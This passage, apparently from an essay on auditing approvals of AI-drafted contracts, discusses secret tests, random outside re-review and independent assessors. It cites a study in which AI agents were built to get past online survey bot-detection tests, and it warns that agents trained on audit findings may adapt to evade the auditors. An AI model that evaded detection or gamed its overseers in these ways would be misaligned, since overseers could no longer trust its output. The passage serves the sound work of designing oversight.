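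Changing the tests without notice also helps, as research on online surveys shows. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) combined five tests that only 2.4% of people failed when researchers questioned them in person. Independent experts then built AI agents to get past the tests. The agents whose designers knew nothing about the tests failed every time. The agent whose designer knew the tests fully and could practise was never caught, although the designer did not try to beat one of the five.

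The time and expense that might deter people from using an AI agent on surveys would not deter them on contracts. Zhang and colleagues take some comfort that the successful agent needed 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. But a manager could easily spend $6.23 to approve a million-dollar deal, and slow responses would make her review look more careful. A company therefore has to rely on keeping its tests secret, which is hard if one vendor's software sees the tests of hundreds of customers. Rotating the tests also makes it harder to compare results from year to year, so an auditor might keep a few secret tests constant and change the rest.

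Random re-review by outsiders works without secret tests, because nobody can predict which approvals they will choose. Suppose they re-examine 5% of the manager's approvals and recognise 80% of the bad ones they see. Each of her 19 bad approvals then has a 4% chance of being found, so the chance of finding at least one in a year is 1 − 0.96¹⁹, or about 54%. Re-examining 15% would raise it to about 91%. One missed fault would not prove that she rubber-stamps, so the company should pool the results, as it would with planted faults.

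The outsiders must do more than repeat her review. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks may fail because the checkers can be misled in the same way. In their experiment, the correct answers came from several people working without time limits and from an average of 34 tests per program, while reviewers wrote about two. For a contract, a deep re-review might include the negotiation record, market prices and what happened after signing. The company should also withhold some of the results from whoever trains the negotiating agent. Training on the faults outsiders find should improve the drafts, but if the training uses all of them, agents will start to adapt to the outsiders as well.

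It also matters who does the measuring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should oversee it, and Hsu and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for tests run by a qualified independent assessor. People with a stake can still be right. In the survey dispute, Zhang and colleagues found that 6.0% of respondents on Prolific failed their tests, compared with 41% on the worst platform, which supports the Prolific-linked researchers' view of their own platform. But the finding was easier to believe because it came from outsiders who had also tested Prolific's competitors.

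An assessor whom the company chooses and pays still has a reason to please it, like a bank hired to write a fairness opinion. The company's board or regulator could reduce this problem by drawing the assessor at random from a qualified list, paying the same fee whatever the result, and letting the assessor choose which contracts to review.
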